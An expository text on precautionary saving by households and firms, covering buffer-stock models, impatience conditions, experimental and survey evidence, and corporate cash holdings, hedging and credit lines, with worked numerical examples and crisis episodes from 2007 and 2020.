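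Risk makes her save more only if it affects whether the limit stops her from borrowing. If her second-year income could be either $50 or $70, she would want to borrow in both cases, so she would save $20 this year, just as she would if she were certain of $60. Carroll and Kimball prove that risk makes a quadratic saver save more if the limit would bind in some outcomes but not in others. People who save to stay away from the limit seldom reach it, which may explain why many households call precaution their main reason for saving although few say that lenders have ever turned them down.

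The effects of a borrowing limit and a risk on saving do not always add up, however. Carroll and Kimball give the example of a pensioner who cannot borrow against her future pension. If she also faces possible nursing-home bills, she may save so much for them that the borrowing limit no longer affects her.

### When there is no target

A target exists only if the household is impatient enough. Carroll's condition for impatience is

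(r − δ)/γ < g,

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the household discounts future utility, γ is relative risk aversion and g is the growth rate of income. The left side is roughly how fast the household would want its spending to grow if its income were certain. A high interest rate rewards waiting and a high discount rate discourages it, while a large γ makes the household prefer steady spending whatever the two rates are. In words, a household is impatient if it would like its spending to grow more slowly than its income. Over a whole life, spending and income must have the same present value, so spending that grows more slowly has to start higher. A household with no savings would therefore want to borrow.

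With Carroll's main assumptions, the left side is about −3.3 per cent and the right side is 2 per cent. Without risk, spending would shrink by about 3.3 per cent a year. Precautionary saving lowers spending now, which makes it grow faster later, and this effect weakens as the reserve gets larger. At the target reserve, it adds about 5.3 percentage points to spending growth, so spending grows at the same rate as income.

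Carroll believed that this condition was necessary but not sufficient. Carroll and Shanker give a stricter one:

((1 + r)/(1 + δ))^(1/γ) × E[1/ψ] / (1 + g) < 1.

Here ψ is the yearly permanent shock to income. It averages 1, so a value of 0.9 means that permanent income ends up 10 per cent lower than expected. The new term, E[1/ψ], is slightly greater than 1, because a 10 per cent fall in income raises the ratio of savings to income by 11 per cent, while a 10 per cent rise lowers it by only 9 per cent. With Carroll's numbers the left side is about 0.96, so a target exists. (Carroll and Shanker also need two weaker conditions to make sure that the household's problem has a sensible solution.)

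If this condition fails but would hold without E[1/ψ], a single household may have no target even though the population as a whole has one. Some households' savings can then grow without limit relative to their income. This often happens because their income has collapsed, and these households make up little of the national total.

A more patient saver may have no target. In 2000, Gary Chamberlain and Charles Wilson studied a saver who lives forever and whose income keeps fluctuating unpredictably. They proved that if the interest rate is on average at least as high as his discount rate, his spending eventually grows without bound, with probability one. To fund that spending, he must accumulate wealth without bound.

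In the borderline case, where the two rates are equal, this saver would spend the same amount every year if his income were constant and certain, and he would have no reason to accumulate anything. When his income is uncertain, his best plan makes the value of an extra dollar today at least as high as its expected value next year. The value of a dollar to him is therefore never expected to rise, and it cannot fall below zero, so by a theorem in probability it must eventually settle down. But as long as his wealth is finite, each surprise in his income changes his spending, and with it the value of a dollar. That value can therefore settle only at zero, which for standard utility functions means unlimited spending.

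If the interest rate is above the discount rate, the saver would accumulate wealth even without risk, so uncertainty is the whole explanation only when the two rates are equal. The proof also applies only to a saver who lives forever, and "eventually" may be a very long time. It takes the interest rate as given, but if everyone were this patient, their combined saving would tend to push the rate down until wealth earned a less attractive return.

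Growing income can make the same saver impatient. If r and δ are equal, Carroll's condition holds whenever g is positive. This suggests that one person could be a buffer-stock saver at 30, when she expects regular pay rises, and a more conventional saver at 55, when the rises have stopped and she is preparing for retirement. Carroll also raised this possibility.

### A laboratory test of risk and borrowing limits

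Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how much a household could borrow or what it expected to earn. Duffy and Orland controlled both in an experiment reported in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (2025). They gave 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, three-period "lives" with an uncertain income in each period. Income averaged 70 units for everyone, but varied between 35 and 105 for 100 of the students and between 60 and 80 for the other 50. Each student knew the rules in advance and played 15 lives in which they could borrow in the second period and 15 in which they could not. Their pay rose with the logarithm of what they spent in each period, which gave them a prudent utility function. The experiment tested whether they acted on it.

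More variable income raised saving, as the theory predicts. In the first period, students with the wider range of incomes saved 7.2 units more on average when there was no borrowing limit ahead, and 7.5 units more when there was. Students did not save more in the first period when they knew they couldn't borrow in the second, although the theory predicts that they should. They saved about 1.7 units less with the wide range of incomes and 2.0 units less with the narrow one.

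This is weak evidence against the theory, because Duffy and Orland had too few students to detect the predicted effect reliably. Their fitted predictions imply that the limit should have raised first-period saving by only about 1 unit with the wide range and 0.4 with the narrow one.

They also found that many students disliked debt. Between 69 and 85 per cent of decisions were to save when saving was the best choice, but only 52 to 63 per cent were to borrow when borrowing was best. Adding a borrowing limit changes little for someone who already refuses to borrow.

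Dislike of debt may also explain part of the effect of variable income, though this is an inference from the results. Someone who saves in good periods but won't borrow in bad ones will save more on average when her income varies more, whether or not she is planning for the future. The observed effect was well above the roughly 4 units that the fitted predictions imply, which is consistent with this explanation.

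### Estimates from household wealth

To estimate how much of households' actual wealth is precautionary, researchers usually compare people who face different amounts of income risk. They measure how much more wealth people with riskier incomes hold, then calculate how much less households would hold if there were no income risk.

In 1992, Luigi Guiso, Tullio Jappelli and Daniele Terlizzese published one of the lowest estimates of precautionary wealth, about 2 per cent of households' net worth. They measured directly how uncertain people felt, using a 1989 Bank of Italy survey that asked how likely people thought various changes in their earnings were over the following year. Households that felt more uncertain held more wealth.

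Carroll and Andrew Samwick reached a very different answer in 1998. They measured risk by how much incomes in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics had varied. Ventura and Horioka report that Carroll and Samwick attributed between 32 and 50 per cent of their sample's wealth to the uncertainty that households faced beyond that of the lowest-risk group. Even that group faces some risk, so if the method is right, the total precautionary share would be higher.

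Asking households about next year's earnings probably understates their risk, while using the past variation in their income probably overstates it. A question about next year cannot distinguish a fall in income that lasts one year from a permanent one, though losing $5,000 every year for 30 years costs a household $150,000. Past variation includes permanent changes, but it also includes changes that the household expected or chose, such as a parent's decision to work part-time.

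Business owners are another reason for the high estimates. Their incomes are unusually volatile. In Carroll's data, leaving out self-employed households removed 14 per cent of the observations but more than half of the years with almost no income. Business owners also hold a lot of wealth because they need capital for the business and often have no employer's pension. If every employee had $50,000 and every business owner had $400,000, however risky their own incomes were, a researcher who pooled them would find that people with riskier incomes were much wealthier. The researcher might conclude that they were saving as a precaution, although nobody was.

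Erik Hurst and his co-authors showed in 2010 that something like this had happened. In data from the same American survey for the 1980s and 1990s, mixing business owners with other households produced a large estimate of the precautionary share of wealth. When they allowed for the difference between the groups, the estimate fell to less than 10 per cent of total wealth.

People's choice of job has the opposite effect, as the West German civil servants showed. In their 2005 study of reunification, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln compared East and West Germans in a large panel survey of households to judge how much researchers underestimate precautionary saving when cautious people choose safe jobs. They concluded that the underestimate could be substantial. They also found that this sorting makes a country's total precautionary wealth much smaller, because the people who would save most against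 risk choose jobs with less of it.

Some of the disagreement arises because the percentages measure different things. A household that earns $50,000 and keeps Carroll's target reserve of $22,000 holds 88 per cent of its wealth as a precaution if it owns $25,000 in total, but 9 per cent if it owns $250,000, including a house and a pension fund. Estimates for young renters and middle-aged homeowners can therefore differ enormously even if both groups behave in the same way. Other studies estimate the precautionary share of saving, which is a flow, rather than of wealth. Ventura and Horioka cite Skinner's estimate of 56 per cent for the United States and Dardanoni's of more than 60 per cent for Britain, neither of which is comparable with the 2 per cent from Italy. They also cite a 2019 literature survey by Lugilde and colleagues, which found convincing evidence that the precautionary motive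 exists but no consensus on its size.

Studies of how fast spending grows can also miss the precautionary motive. Karen Dynan's low estimates of prudence came from testing whether spending grew faster in American households whose spending was less predictable, as the two-year theory implies. Carroll objected that buffer-stock households would not show this pattern however prudent they were. Once they have reached their target reserves, their spending grows at the same rate as their incomes, so more risk leads them to hold a larger reserve but doesn't make their spending grow faster. He also doubted that the quarterly changes in spending in Dynan's data measured uncertainty, since many of them could come from holidays or school fees.

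A more direct test checks whether households return to a target level of wealth. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007), in *Household Saving Behavior*, derived such a test from the model and applied it to working-age Italians surveyed in 2002 and 2004. The model predicts that people below their target will try to save more and people above it will spend more. Duffy and Orland report that the Italian data rejected the model's predictions. But they also cite a 2025 study by Jappelli and Pistaferri, which found that people raise or lower their target wealth about one for one with their permanent income, as the model implies.

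Duffy and Orland also cite Fulford, who found in 2015 that income uncertainty had no effect on households' liquid savings and that households preferred to save for unexpected expenses. If he is right, many people keep a reserve for expenses such as a broken boiler rather than for the loss of a job. Comparisons based only on income risk would then find little precautionary saving, even among households that do a lot of it.

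## A firm whose outside finance can fail

A company that is indifferent to risk may still hold a lot of cash if outside finance, meaning money from lenders or investors, costs more than money it already has. This gives it a reason to keep a reserve that the risk-neutral saver did not have. A large company ought to be similarly indifferent to risk, since its owners are mostly investors who each bear a small part of it.

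### What a dollar is worth inside the firm

Suppose a toy maker can build a production line next year that costs $100 and returns $130. Its cash flow next year will be either $60 or $140, with equal probability. If it runs short, it can raise outside money at an extra cost of 30 cents per dollar. It has some spare cash now, which it could pay out to its owners or hold until next year at a loss of 2 cents per dollar.

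With no reserve, the toy maker can pay for the production line with its own money in a good year and makes a profit of $30. In a bad year it is $40 short, pays an extra $12 to raise the money and makes only $18. Its average profit is $24. A dollar of reserve would cost 2 cents and save 30 cents in the bad year, or 15 cents on average. The toy maker should therefore hold a reserve of $40, which covers the whole shortage, and no more, because any further dollar would save nothing.

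| Cash flow | Extra cost of outside money, per dollar | Best reserve | Average profit without a reserve | Average profit with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | 30 cents | $0 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $60 or $140 | 30 cents | $40 | $24.00 | $29.20 |
| $20 or $180 | 30 cents | $80 | $18.00 | $28.40 |
| $60 or $140 | None | $0 | $30.00 | $30.00 |

Average cash flow is $100 in every row. Doubling the gap between good and bad years doubles the reserve, but only because outside money is expensive. If outside money cost nothing extra, the toy maker could raise $40 whenever it needed to and would have no reason to pay for holding cash.

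The toy maker holds cash, even though it doesn't dislike risk, because a dollar inside the firm is worth $1.30 when the firm is short of money and $1 when it isn't. The borrowing limit in the last section had a similar effect on the quadratic saver, who saved as if she were prudent even though she wasn't. An agent's circumstances can therefore make it cautious even if its preferences don't, and this could apply to an AI agent that depends on its operators for money.

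If many different cash flows are possible, the toy maker should add to its reserve until the chance of needing the next dollar has fallen to

carrying cost ÷ extra cost of outside money,

which is 2/30, or 1 in 15. For example, if every cash flow between $60 and $140 is equally likely, it holds about $34.70 and accepts a 1 in 15 chance of having to raise a few dollars more. If bad years came less often than one year in 15, it would hold nothing.

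This changes if there are times when no one will lend at any price. Being $40 short then costs the toy maker its whole $30 profit, since it can't build three-fifths of a production line. A $40 reserve costs 80 cents, so it is worth holding if the chance of being $40 short with no lender is more than about 2.7 per cent, or 1 in 37. A smaller reserve wouldn't help, because the firm still couldn't build the line. A firm that can normally borrow at no extra cost may therefore hold as much cash as one that always pays 30 cents extra.

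### Why outside money costs more

Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, built a general theory on this difference in cost. They were mainly interested in hedging, which means signing contracts that pay the firm in bad years and cost it money in good ones. They argued that hedging adds value if it helps a firm have enough money of its own when a good investment comes along.

Until the 1970s, most finance specialists thought hedging by companies was pointless. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller had shown in the 1950s that, if capital markets work perfectly, how a company pays for its investments does not change their value. Investors who disliked a company's risks could offset them by buying other shares.

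*A Framework for Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) explains why companies can struggle to raise outside money. Investors cannot easily tell what a company is worth. Managers are reluctant to sell shares when they think the price is too low, so investors take a new issue as a sign that the shares are overpriced, and the price drops by about 3 per cent on average. Debt is easier to value, but lenders avoid a company that already owes a lot, because it may use their money to pay off its older debts. Companies therefore prefer to use their own earnings, then debt, and new shares only as a last resort.

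If a company worth $1 billion issues $100 million of new shares and its share price falls by 3 per cent, its existing owners lose $30 million, or 30 cents for every dollar raised. Some of this loss may only correct a price that was too high, so 30 cents may overstate the true cost. Fees alone are much lower, at about 5 cents per dollar on the first million in one estimate for large American firms. At 5 cents, the toy maker would still hold $40, because its 50 per cent chance of a bad year is above the 40 per cent needed to justify the reserve. A firm with a 20 per cent chance of a bad year would hold nothing.

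Froot and colleagues illustrate their argument with an imaginary drug company, Omega, which sells half its products abroad. Depending on exchange rates, its cash flow will be $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, with equal probability. It would like to spend $200 million on research, which would bring in future income worth $290 million. If it can spend only $100 million, that income falls to $160 million. Omega has too much debt to borrow more and doesn't want to sell shares, so if its cash flow is only $100 million, it has to cut its research and loses $130 million of future income.

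Currency contracts could pay Omega $100 million when the exchange rate is bad and take $100 million from it when the rate is good. The payment would be worth $130 million to Omega because it would go into research, while the loss would cost it only $100 million. Omega would therefore gain $10 million on average. By the same arithmetic, a cash reserve of $100 million would also gain it $10 million, less $2 million if holding cash costs 2 cents per dollar. The contracts are cheaper, but Omega can buy them only for risks that someone else is willing to trade, and no bank sells a contract that covers the risk of children disliking a toy.

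The value of a reserve also depends on when good investments turn up. If the toy maker would want a new production line only after a successful year, it would already have the money. *Embracing Risk* (Babenko and Tserlukevich, 2016) shows that expensive outside finance can even discourage hedging, because a firm can abandon investments that look unprofitable and expand those that look good. Suppose the toy maker would build nothing in a bad year but $180 worth of production lines in a good one. In the good year, it would be $40 short with a cash flow of $140, but $80 short if it had hedged to fix its cash flow at $100. A cash reserve would still help, but this time the toy maker would spend it in the good year.

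In *Is Cash Negative Debt?* (2007), Acharya, Almeida and Campello found a related pattern among firms with poor access to outside finance. Some of these firms had a strong need to move money into years when their cash flow was low but their opportunities were good. They saved cash out of their cash flow instead of paying down debt, while firms with little such need did the opposite. This makes sense if firms expect borrowing to be difficult in a bad year, but is hard to explain if cash and unused borrowing capacity are interchangeable.

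### Which firms save out of cash flow

If firms hold cash because outside finance is expensive, firms with poor access to it should save some of any extra cash flow, and firms with good access should have no need to. Almeida, Campello and Weisbach tested this in 2004 using data on American manufacturers from 1971 to 2000. They measured how much of each additional dollar of cash flow a firm added to its cash holdings, controlling for its size and investment opportunities. They had no direct measure of access to finance, so they used several indirect ones, including the four in this table.

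| Sign of poor access | Cash saved per extra dollar, poor access | Cash saved per extra dollar, good access |
|---|---|---|
| Low payments to shareholders | 5.9 cents | −0.7 cents |
| Small size | 6.2 cents | 1.0 cent |
| No rating for its bonds | 5.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| No rating for its short-term debt | 5.1 cents | 1.1 cents |

None of the figures for firms with good access is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Corporate Demand for Liquidity*, also found that firms with poor access saved a larger share of their cash inflows during recessions.

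The pattern has lasted reasonably well. Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2021), in *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, extended the data to 2019 and used the same four signs plus two new ones. The difference was clear on five of the six signs and weak on the other, payments to shareholders. They suspect that these payments have become a poor sign of access because many companies now buy back shares for other reasons. But when they repeated the test on the original period, firms with and without bond ratings saved similar amounts, 3.7 and 4.7 cents.

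The main challenge came from *The Corporate Propensity to Save* (Riddick and Whited, 2009). The firm in its model is a longer-lived, more detailed version of the toy maker. It is risk-neutral and can invest, save or raise money every year. Holding cash is costly because the firm pays tax on the interest. At a 4 per cent interest rate and a 35 per cent tax rate, for example, the tax is 1.4 cents per dollar of cash a year. The firm never saves if outside finance costs nothing extra, but if outside finance is expensive, it saves until the expected reduction in future financing costs from another dollar of cash equals the tax on that dollar's interest.

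Like the toy maker, this firm holds more cash when its income is more uncertain or outside finance costs more. But when its cash flow rises, it usually spends some of its cash. A toy maker with a hit has more money coming in, but it also has a reason to spend cash on a second production line right away, because the hit will probably sell well next year too. When sales are weak, new machinery is a poor investment, so the firm builds up cash instead.

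The dispute is partly about how to measure investment opportunities. The usual measure, Tobin's q, is a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets, and it is only a rough guide. In a 2007 draft of their article, Riddick and Whited used data from the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. With the usual method, they found that firms in all six countries saved part of any extra cash flow. After they corrected for errors in q, the estimated effect of extra cash flow on saving was negative in all six, and statistically significant in three.

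The draft also gives rough figures that show how the sign can change. Before allowing for q, a firm saves about 15 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow. The part due to better opportunities is the effect of q on saving multiplied by the amount q tends to rise with cash flow, which is about 2. The usual method puts the effect of q at about 0.02, so what is left is

0.15 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.11.

Errors in q make its effect look too small. The corrected estimate is about 0.2, which gives

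0.15 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.25.

Both calculations use the same data. Almeida and colleagues reply that a firm with free access to finance has no reason to link its cash to its opportunities, so errors in q matter less here than in studies of investment. They also tried other corrections based on past values of q and still found that firms with poor access to finance save more. The sign of the effect therefore depends on which correction one trusts.

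The dispute matters more for using saving rates to identify firms with poor access to finance than for the size of reserves. In Riddick and Whited's model, a firm that faces more expensive finance holds a larger reserve but also spends more of it when a good opportunity arrives. A firm that saves little of its cash flow may therefore need cash the most. Riddick and Whited also found that uncertain income affects saving more than access to finance does. *Firms from Financially Developed Economies Do Not Save Less* supports this with a comparison across countries. Developed financial markets make it easier to raise money, but they also encourage innovative firms whose cash flow is harder to predict, and the two effects on saving offset each other.

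Firms' behavior in very bad years is less ambiguous. In *The Corporate Propensity to Dissave*, Nanda and Vadilyev (2024) show that firms run down their liquid assets when their cash flow is negative. They interpret this as a willingness to absorb losses to keep assets that could become productive again. For example, a toy maker might use its reserve to avoid selling a factory after one bad Christmas.

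### Waiting before investing

A firm may also hold cash because uncertainty has led it to delay an investment. Suppose a factory costs $100 to build and can't be resold. In a year, the firm will learn whether the factory is worth $160 or $80, with equal probability. Building now gains the firm $20 on average. If it waits, it can choose not to build if the value is $80, so it gains $60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $30 on average. Waiting is therefore better even if the delay costs the firm $5.

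If the two possible values were $130 and $110, the average would still be $120, but the firm would want to build in either case. Waiting would then cost $5 and gain nothing. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because the firm can still build if the value turns out to be high, and can avoid a decision it couldn't undo if the value turns out to be low.

Meanwhile, the $100 in the bank looks like a precautionary reserve in the company's accounts, but the firm would spend it after good news, whereas the toy maker in the first example spends its $40 in a bad year. Waiting alone doesn't explain why the firm keeps the money, because with free outside finance it could pay the $100 to its owners now and raise it again when it decided to build.

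Nicholas Bloom showed in 2009 that, in an economy of firms like this, a jump in uncertainty can freeze hiring and investment. Di Nola (2018), in *Idiosyncratic Firm Risk, Cash Holdings and Lumpy Investment*, studied how the same kind of friction affects cash holdings while trying to explain their long rise at American companies. In his model, firms pay a large fixed cost whenever they invest, so they invest rarely and in large amounts. Issuing shares is also expensive for them and they can borrow only up to a limit, so they save in advance.

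In his model, greater volatility raises cash holdings about twice as much with these fixed costs as without them. He also found that the link between volatility and cash was stronger in American industries where investment comes in bursts. Delay and expensive finance therefore reinforce each other. When a study finds that volatile firms hold more cash, some of that cash may be there for reasons other than covering a bad year.

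### Investment after August 2007

If reserves protect investment, firms with more cash should cut investment less when outside finance becomes scarce. This is hard to test in ordinary times. Froot and colleagues give the example of Dresser Industries, which made equipment for energy producers. World oil prices halved in the first half of 1986, and Dresser's operating profit for the year fell from $292 million to $149 million, while its capital spending fell from $122 million to $71 million. Dresser may have lacked the cash to invest, but its customers had also stopped buying, so it may simply have had fewer worthwhile projects.

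The credit crisis that began in August 2007 is a better test, because it started with losses on American home loans and reached most companies through their lenders before it reached their customers. In *Costly External Finance, Corporate Investment, and the Subprime Mortgage Credit Crisis*, Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy (2009) compared the investment of 3,668 listed American companies, excluding financial firms and utilities, in the year before July 2007 and the year after. They used the companies' cash holdings from mid-2006, so that the figures would not reflect adjustments made in response to the crisis.

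The study divided the companies into three groups by how much cash they held. The group with the least cash cut its capital spending from 2.01 to 1.76 per cent of assets per quarter, a fall of 12.5 per cent. Spending fell less in the middle group, by an amount that could have been due to chance, and hardly changed in the group with the most cash.

Duchin and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for cash flow and Tobin's q, a company with no cash cut its quarterly investment by 0.179 per cent of its assets, about a tenth of the average rate. A company with 36.5 per cent of its assets in cash made no cut. In industries that usually relied on outside finance, the cut for a company with no cash was about a fifth of the average rate. Companies also cut investment more if they had a lot of debt due within a year, after subtracting their cash, but long-term debt made no clear difference. These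 results fit a shortage of finance, because a withdrawal by lenders hurts companies that need to replace a loan this year but not those whose loans have ten years to run.

The researchers checked whether cash-rich companies would have invested more even without the crisis, perhaps because they were saving for projects planned for 2008. They repeated the test for imaginary crises in the summers of 2003 to 2006. Companies with more cash did not raise their investment relative to the others in any of those years, and in two of them their relative investment fell significantly. Investment fell after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which reduced demand much more than the supply of finance, but companies with more cash cut theirs by more. The post-2007 results also held when the researchers measured cash four years before the crisis.

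The crisis also weakened the case against holding cash that seemed unnecessary. Economists often estimate how much cash a company needs from its size, its opportunities and how volatile cash flow has been in its industry, and call the rest "excess". Companies with excess cash equal to 11 per cent of their assets did not reduce their investment during the crisis. Duchin and colleagues point out that the usual estimates look back ten years or less, so they miss credit crises that are rarer than that. Similarly, in the buffer-stock model, the risk of a rare year without income affects a household's savings target more than ordinary ups and downs in income do.

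Investors seem to have valued the cash too. By the end of 2007, shares in the fifth of companies with the most cash had outperformed shares in the fifth with the least by about 15 percentage points. The two groups had moved together before the crisis, which suggests that the market had not anticipated it.

From July 2008 to March 2009 investment kept falling, but the cash a company had held in mid-2006 no longer made a statistically significant difference to the decline. One explanation is that demand had collapsed. If the production line would return $95 instead of $130, the toy maker would not build it however much cash it had. Another is that companies had already drawn down their reserves. Average cash fell from 19.0 to 15.8 per cent of assets between mid-2006 and mid-2008. The evidence that cash protects investment is therefore much stronger for a loss of access to finance than for a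 loss of customers.

### Credit lines

The toy maker could also arrange a $40 credit line in advance. A credit line is a bank's commitment, in exchange for a fee, to lend up to a fixed amount whenever the customer asks. If the yearly fee is half a cent per dollar and the bank charges nothing extra on the loan itself, the line costs the toy maker 20 cents a year, compared with 80 cents for holding $40 in cash. Keynes thought a cheap, reliable overdraft like this would make idle cash unnecessary.

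Banks can offer such terms because their customers seldom all need money at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 10 per cent chance of being $40 short, and their bad years are unrelated. If each holds its own reserve, they need $4,000 between them. A bank that serves all of them would lend $400 in an average year, and a reserve of $760 would cover every request in all but about one year in 500. At 2 cents per dollar, holding that reserve costs the bank about 15 cents per firm.

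Now suppose the same event causes every firm's bad year. Each firm still has a 10 per cent chance of being $40 short, but in one year out of ten all 100 firms ask for money at once. To keep its promises, the bank must have access to the full $4,000, which costs 80 cents per firm. The credit line then saves nothing compared with holding cash. If the bank has kept only $760, it will run out after meeting less than a fifth of the requests.

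Acharya, Almeida and Campello (2012), in *Aggregate Risk and the Choice between Cash and Lines of Credit*, use this reasoning to explain why some firms hold cash even though it is expensive. They predict that firms whose fortunes follow the wider economy will pay more for credit lines and rely more on cash. In American data, they found that firms whose asset values moved more closely with the market held more cash relative to their credit lines, and banks charged them higher interest margins. The difference in cash was larger among firms with poor access to finance and when economy-wide risk was high.

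A credit line also has a limit. When Riddick and Whited gave the firm in their model a line secured on its machinery, its cash flow had about half as much effect on its saving as it did without one. Cash was still useful because the firm could need more than the bank had agreed to lend.

For the same reason, it matters when lenders fail as well as how often. Suppose lending stops in one year out of ten, and the toy maker has a bad year half the time. If the two are unrelated, it has a bad year and can't borrow in one year out of 20, and without a reserve it loses $1.50 a year on average. If lending still stops in one year out of ten but only in bad years, this happens twice as often, and the average loss doubles to $3 a year.

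### The dash for cash in March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a shock to almost every company at once. In *The Risk of Being a Fallen Angel and the Corporate Dash for Cash*, Acharya and Steffen (2020) studied how American firms responded, using daily data on drawdowns from individual credit lines. In the first phase, firms of all credit ratings drew on their lines and increased their cash. After the authorities acted to stabilise the markets, only the firms with the highest ratings switched to raising cash in the capital markets.

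Many of these firms were borrowing money to hold as cash. In *Research Spotlight* (2020), a short video from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Acharya attributes this to managers' fear that rating agencies would downgrade their companies. After a downgrade, raising cash might become more expensive or even impossible. A company that has lost its investment-grade rating, which marks its debt as fairly safe, is called a "fallen angel".

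Even a small chance of losing a credit line could be enough to make a firm draw on it. Suppose the toy maker has a $40 credit line and thinks the bank may withdraw it. As before, holding $40 in cash costs 80 cents and protects a profit of $30, so drawing the money now is worthwhile if there is more than about a 2.7 per cent chance that the toy maker will need it and find the line gone. If its managers also expect other firms to borrow from the same bank, they have another reason to draw early, because the bank will have less left to lend them.

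This episode is only partly evidence that credit lines fail in a general crisis. Banks did lend on a large scale, so firms with credit lines got the money they had been promised. According to VoxEU's *Covid-19*, an interview with Steffen, the stock market rewarded companies that had either cash or committed credit lines. Investors evidently saw some value in a bank's promise, but managers were less willing to rely on it and drew the cash while they could.

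The bond market recovered with government help, but not for all companies. New issues were slow until mid-March and sped up after the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced that it would buy corporate bonds, according to a Financial Times article quoted in NYU Stern's *Faculty News*. The programme covered companies with investment-grade ratings and "fallen angels", which had lost theirs. But according to VoxEU, issues by the lowest-rated investment-grade companies, which were closest to a damaging downgrade, stayed mostly flat.

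## American companies and their cash since 1980

If companies hold cash because outside finance is expensive or unreliable, those with unpredictable cash flow should hold more than those with steady cash flow. Researchers can check this for American companies because listed companies report their cash holdings and cash flow every year.

### Which companies hold the most

In February 1996, the car maker Chrysler reached a truce with the investor Kirk Kerkorian, who had been trying to take it over. Chrysler agreed to return to its shareholders any cash and marketable securities above a target of $7.5 billion. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues begin *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* (1999) with this story and ask whether there is a right amount of cash for a company to hold.

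They studied listed American companies from 1971 to 1994, which gave them 87,117 yearly observations. They left out financial firms, because these hold securities as part of their business, and utilities, because regulators sometimes supervise their cash. They divided each company's cash by its other assets instead of the usual total assets, so a company with $20 million of cash and $80 million of other assets has a ratio of 25 per cent rather than 20 per cent. The median ratio was 6.5 per cent, and the median cash holding was $6.28 million.

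Carroll's households return to a target reserve after a shock, and companies seem to do something similar. Among 1,048 companies with complete records, a typical company's cash moved in one year about a third of the way back to its average over the previous five years. But cash also rose and fell with a company's fortunes. When a company spent more than its cash flow, its cash fell by about 22 cents for each dollar of the shortfall. Companies drew less on their cash when it was below their estimated target (12 to 17 cents per dollar) than when it was above it (24 to 36 cents).

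The companies with the most cash differed from those with the least in several ways.

| Average, unless marked | Quarter of companies with the least cash | Quarter with the most cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cash as a share of other assets | 1.3% | 50.8% |
| Size (median assets, 1994 dollars) | $104 million | $55 million |
| Tobin's q (market value divided by book value) | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 1.5% | 5.5% |
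| Cash-flow volatility of the company's industry | 11.1% | 13.6% |

Opler and colleagues fitted an equation that estimates how cash varies with each of these features when the others stay the same. Companies held more cash if they were in volatile industries, spent more on research or had a high Tobin's q. They held less if they were large, had a lot of debt or paid dividends. In 1994, companies with an investment-grade bond rating held about 40 per cent less cash than similar companies without one. These results mostly agree with the theory.

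The effect of volatility was small, however. Opler and colleagues measured it by taking the standard deviation of each company's cash flow, relative to its assets, over as many as 20 years and averaging this across the industry. A quarter of their observations had an industry volatility below 5.6 per cent and a quarter had one above 16.8 per cent. The coefficient on volatility is 0.45, and the equation predicts the logarithm of cash, so moving from the lower figure to the higher one changes the logarithm by

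0.45 × (0.168 − 0.056) ≈ 0.05.

That is about 5 per cent more cash, or $330,000 for the company with $6.28 million. Another version of the equation, which pools all the years, has a coefficient of 1.16 and gives an increase of 14 per cent, or about $870,000. Cash therefore rises by at most 14 per cent when volatility triples, whereas doubling the gap between the toy maker's good and bad years doubled its best reserve.

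When Opler and colleagues compared each company only with itself in other years, the result reversed, and the same increase in volatility went with about 9 per cent less cash. This may be because the volatility measure covers the previous 20 years, so it rises after an industry has been through hard times, when its companies have already spent some of their reserves. Still, the study's evidence for a precautionary effect comes from comparing different companies, not from tracking changes in one company's risk.

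Hedging can protect investment, as a cash reserve does, but companies did not seem to use it in place of cash. Among 216 large companies in 1994, those with hedging contracts covering more than a tenth of their assets held about a third more cash than the others, though the difference was only marginally significant. Companies that face a lot of risk may use both hedging and cash.

### What happens to the extra cash

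Chrysler held $5.1 billion in cash in 1994, over $3.9 billion more than Opler and colleagues' equation predicted for a company with its characteristics. Kerkorian had nevertheless accepted a cash target of $7.5 billion. Ford, IBM and Procter and Gamble also held more than the equation predicted, while Wal-Mart and DuPont held less.

Companies mostly didn't spend their excess cash quickly, which suggests it may not have been truly surplus. Among companies with some excess, the quarter with the least had an average excess of 1.2 per cent of other assets, and the quarter with the most had 58 per cent. Yet their capital spending in the following year differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, even among companies with good investment opportunities. The quarter with the most also spent only slightly more on acquisitions. When companies did lose a large part of their excess cash, it was mainly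 because they had used it to cover operating losses.

Holding less cash than predicted reduced investment by more than holding the same amount extra increased it. Similarly, the toy maker gained nothing from reserves beyond the first $40.

These findings make it harder to tell whether excess cash is wasteful. A company with $58 in cash for every $100 of other assets looks extravagant at first, but prudent if it later loses $40. Opler and colleagues also had no data on credit lines, so some companies with little cash may have had large reserves of bank credit.

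### The rise after 1980

Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, found that the average cash ratio of American industrial companies more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, the average company could have paid off all its debts with its cash. Opler and colleagues saw little long-term change in cash holdings after the 1960s, but they followed median companies of two fixed sizes rather than the average for all companies.

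An earlier draft with the same title, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), covers the years to 2004 and sets out the calculations in detail, although the published version revises its figures. In the draft, the average ratio of cash to assets rises from 10.5 per cent in 1980 to 24.0 per cent in 2004.

This average counts every company equally. Suppose one company has $10 million of assets, 60 per cent of it in cash, and another has $10 billion, 5 per cent of it in cash. Their average cash ratio is 32.5 per cent, but together they hold only about 5 per cent of their assets in cash. The rise in the average therefore reflects changes at the typical listed company, and it could happen without much change in total corporate cash.

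Cash ratios rose among companies of every size, but most sharply among smaller ones. The clearest division was between companies that paid dividends and those that didn't. The average ratio for companies that paid none rose by about 112 per cent between 1980 and 2004, and their median rose from 6.0 to 19.4 per cent. Dividend payers showed no upward trend, and their average was about the same in 2000 as in 1980. They tend to be older and steadier, and they can also free up cash in a bad year by cutting the dividend.

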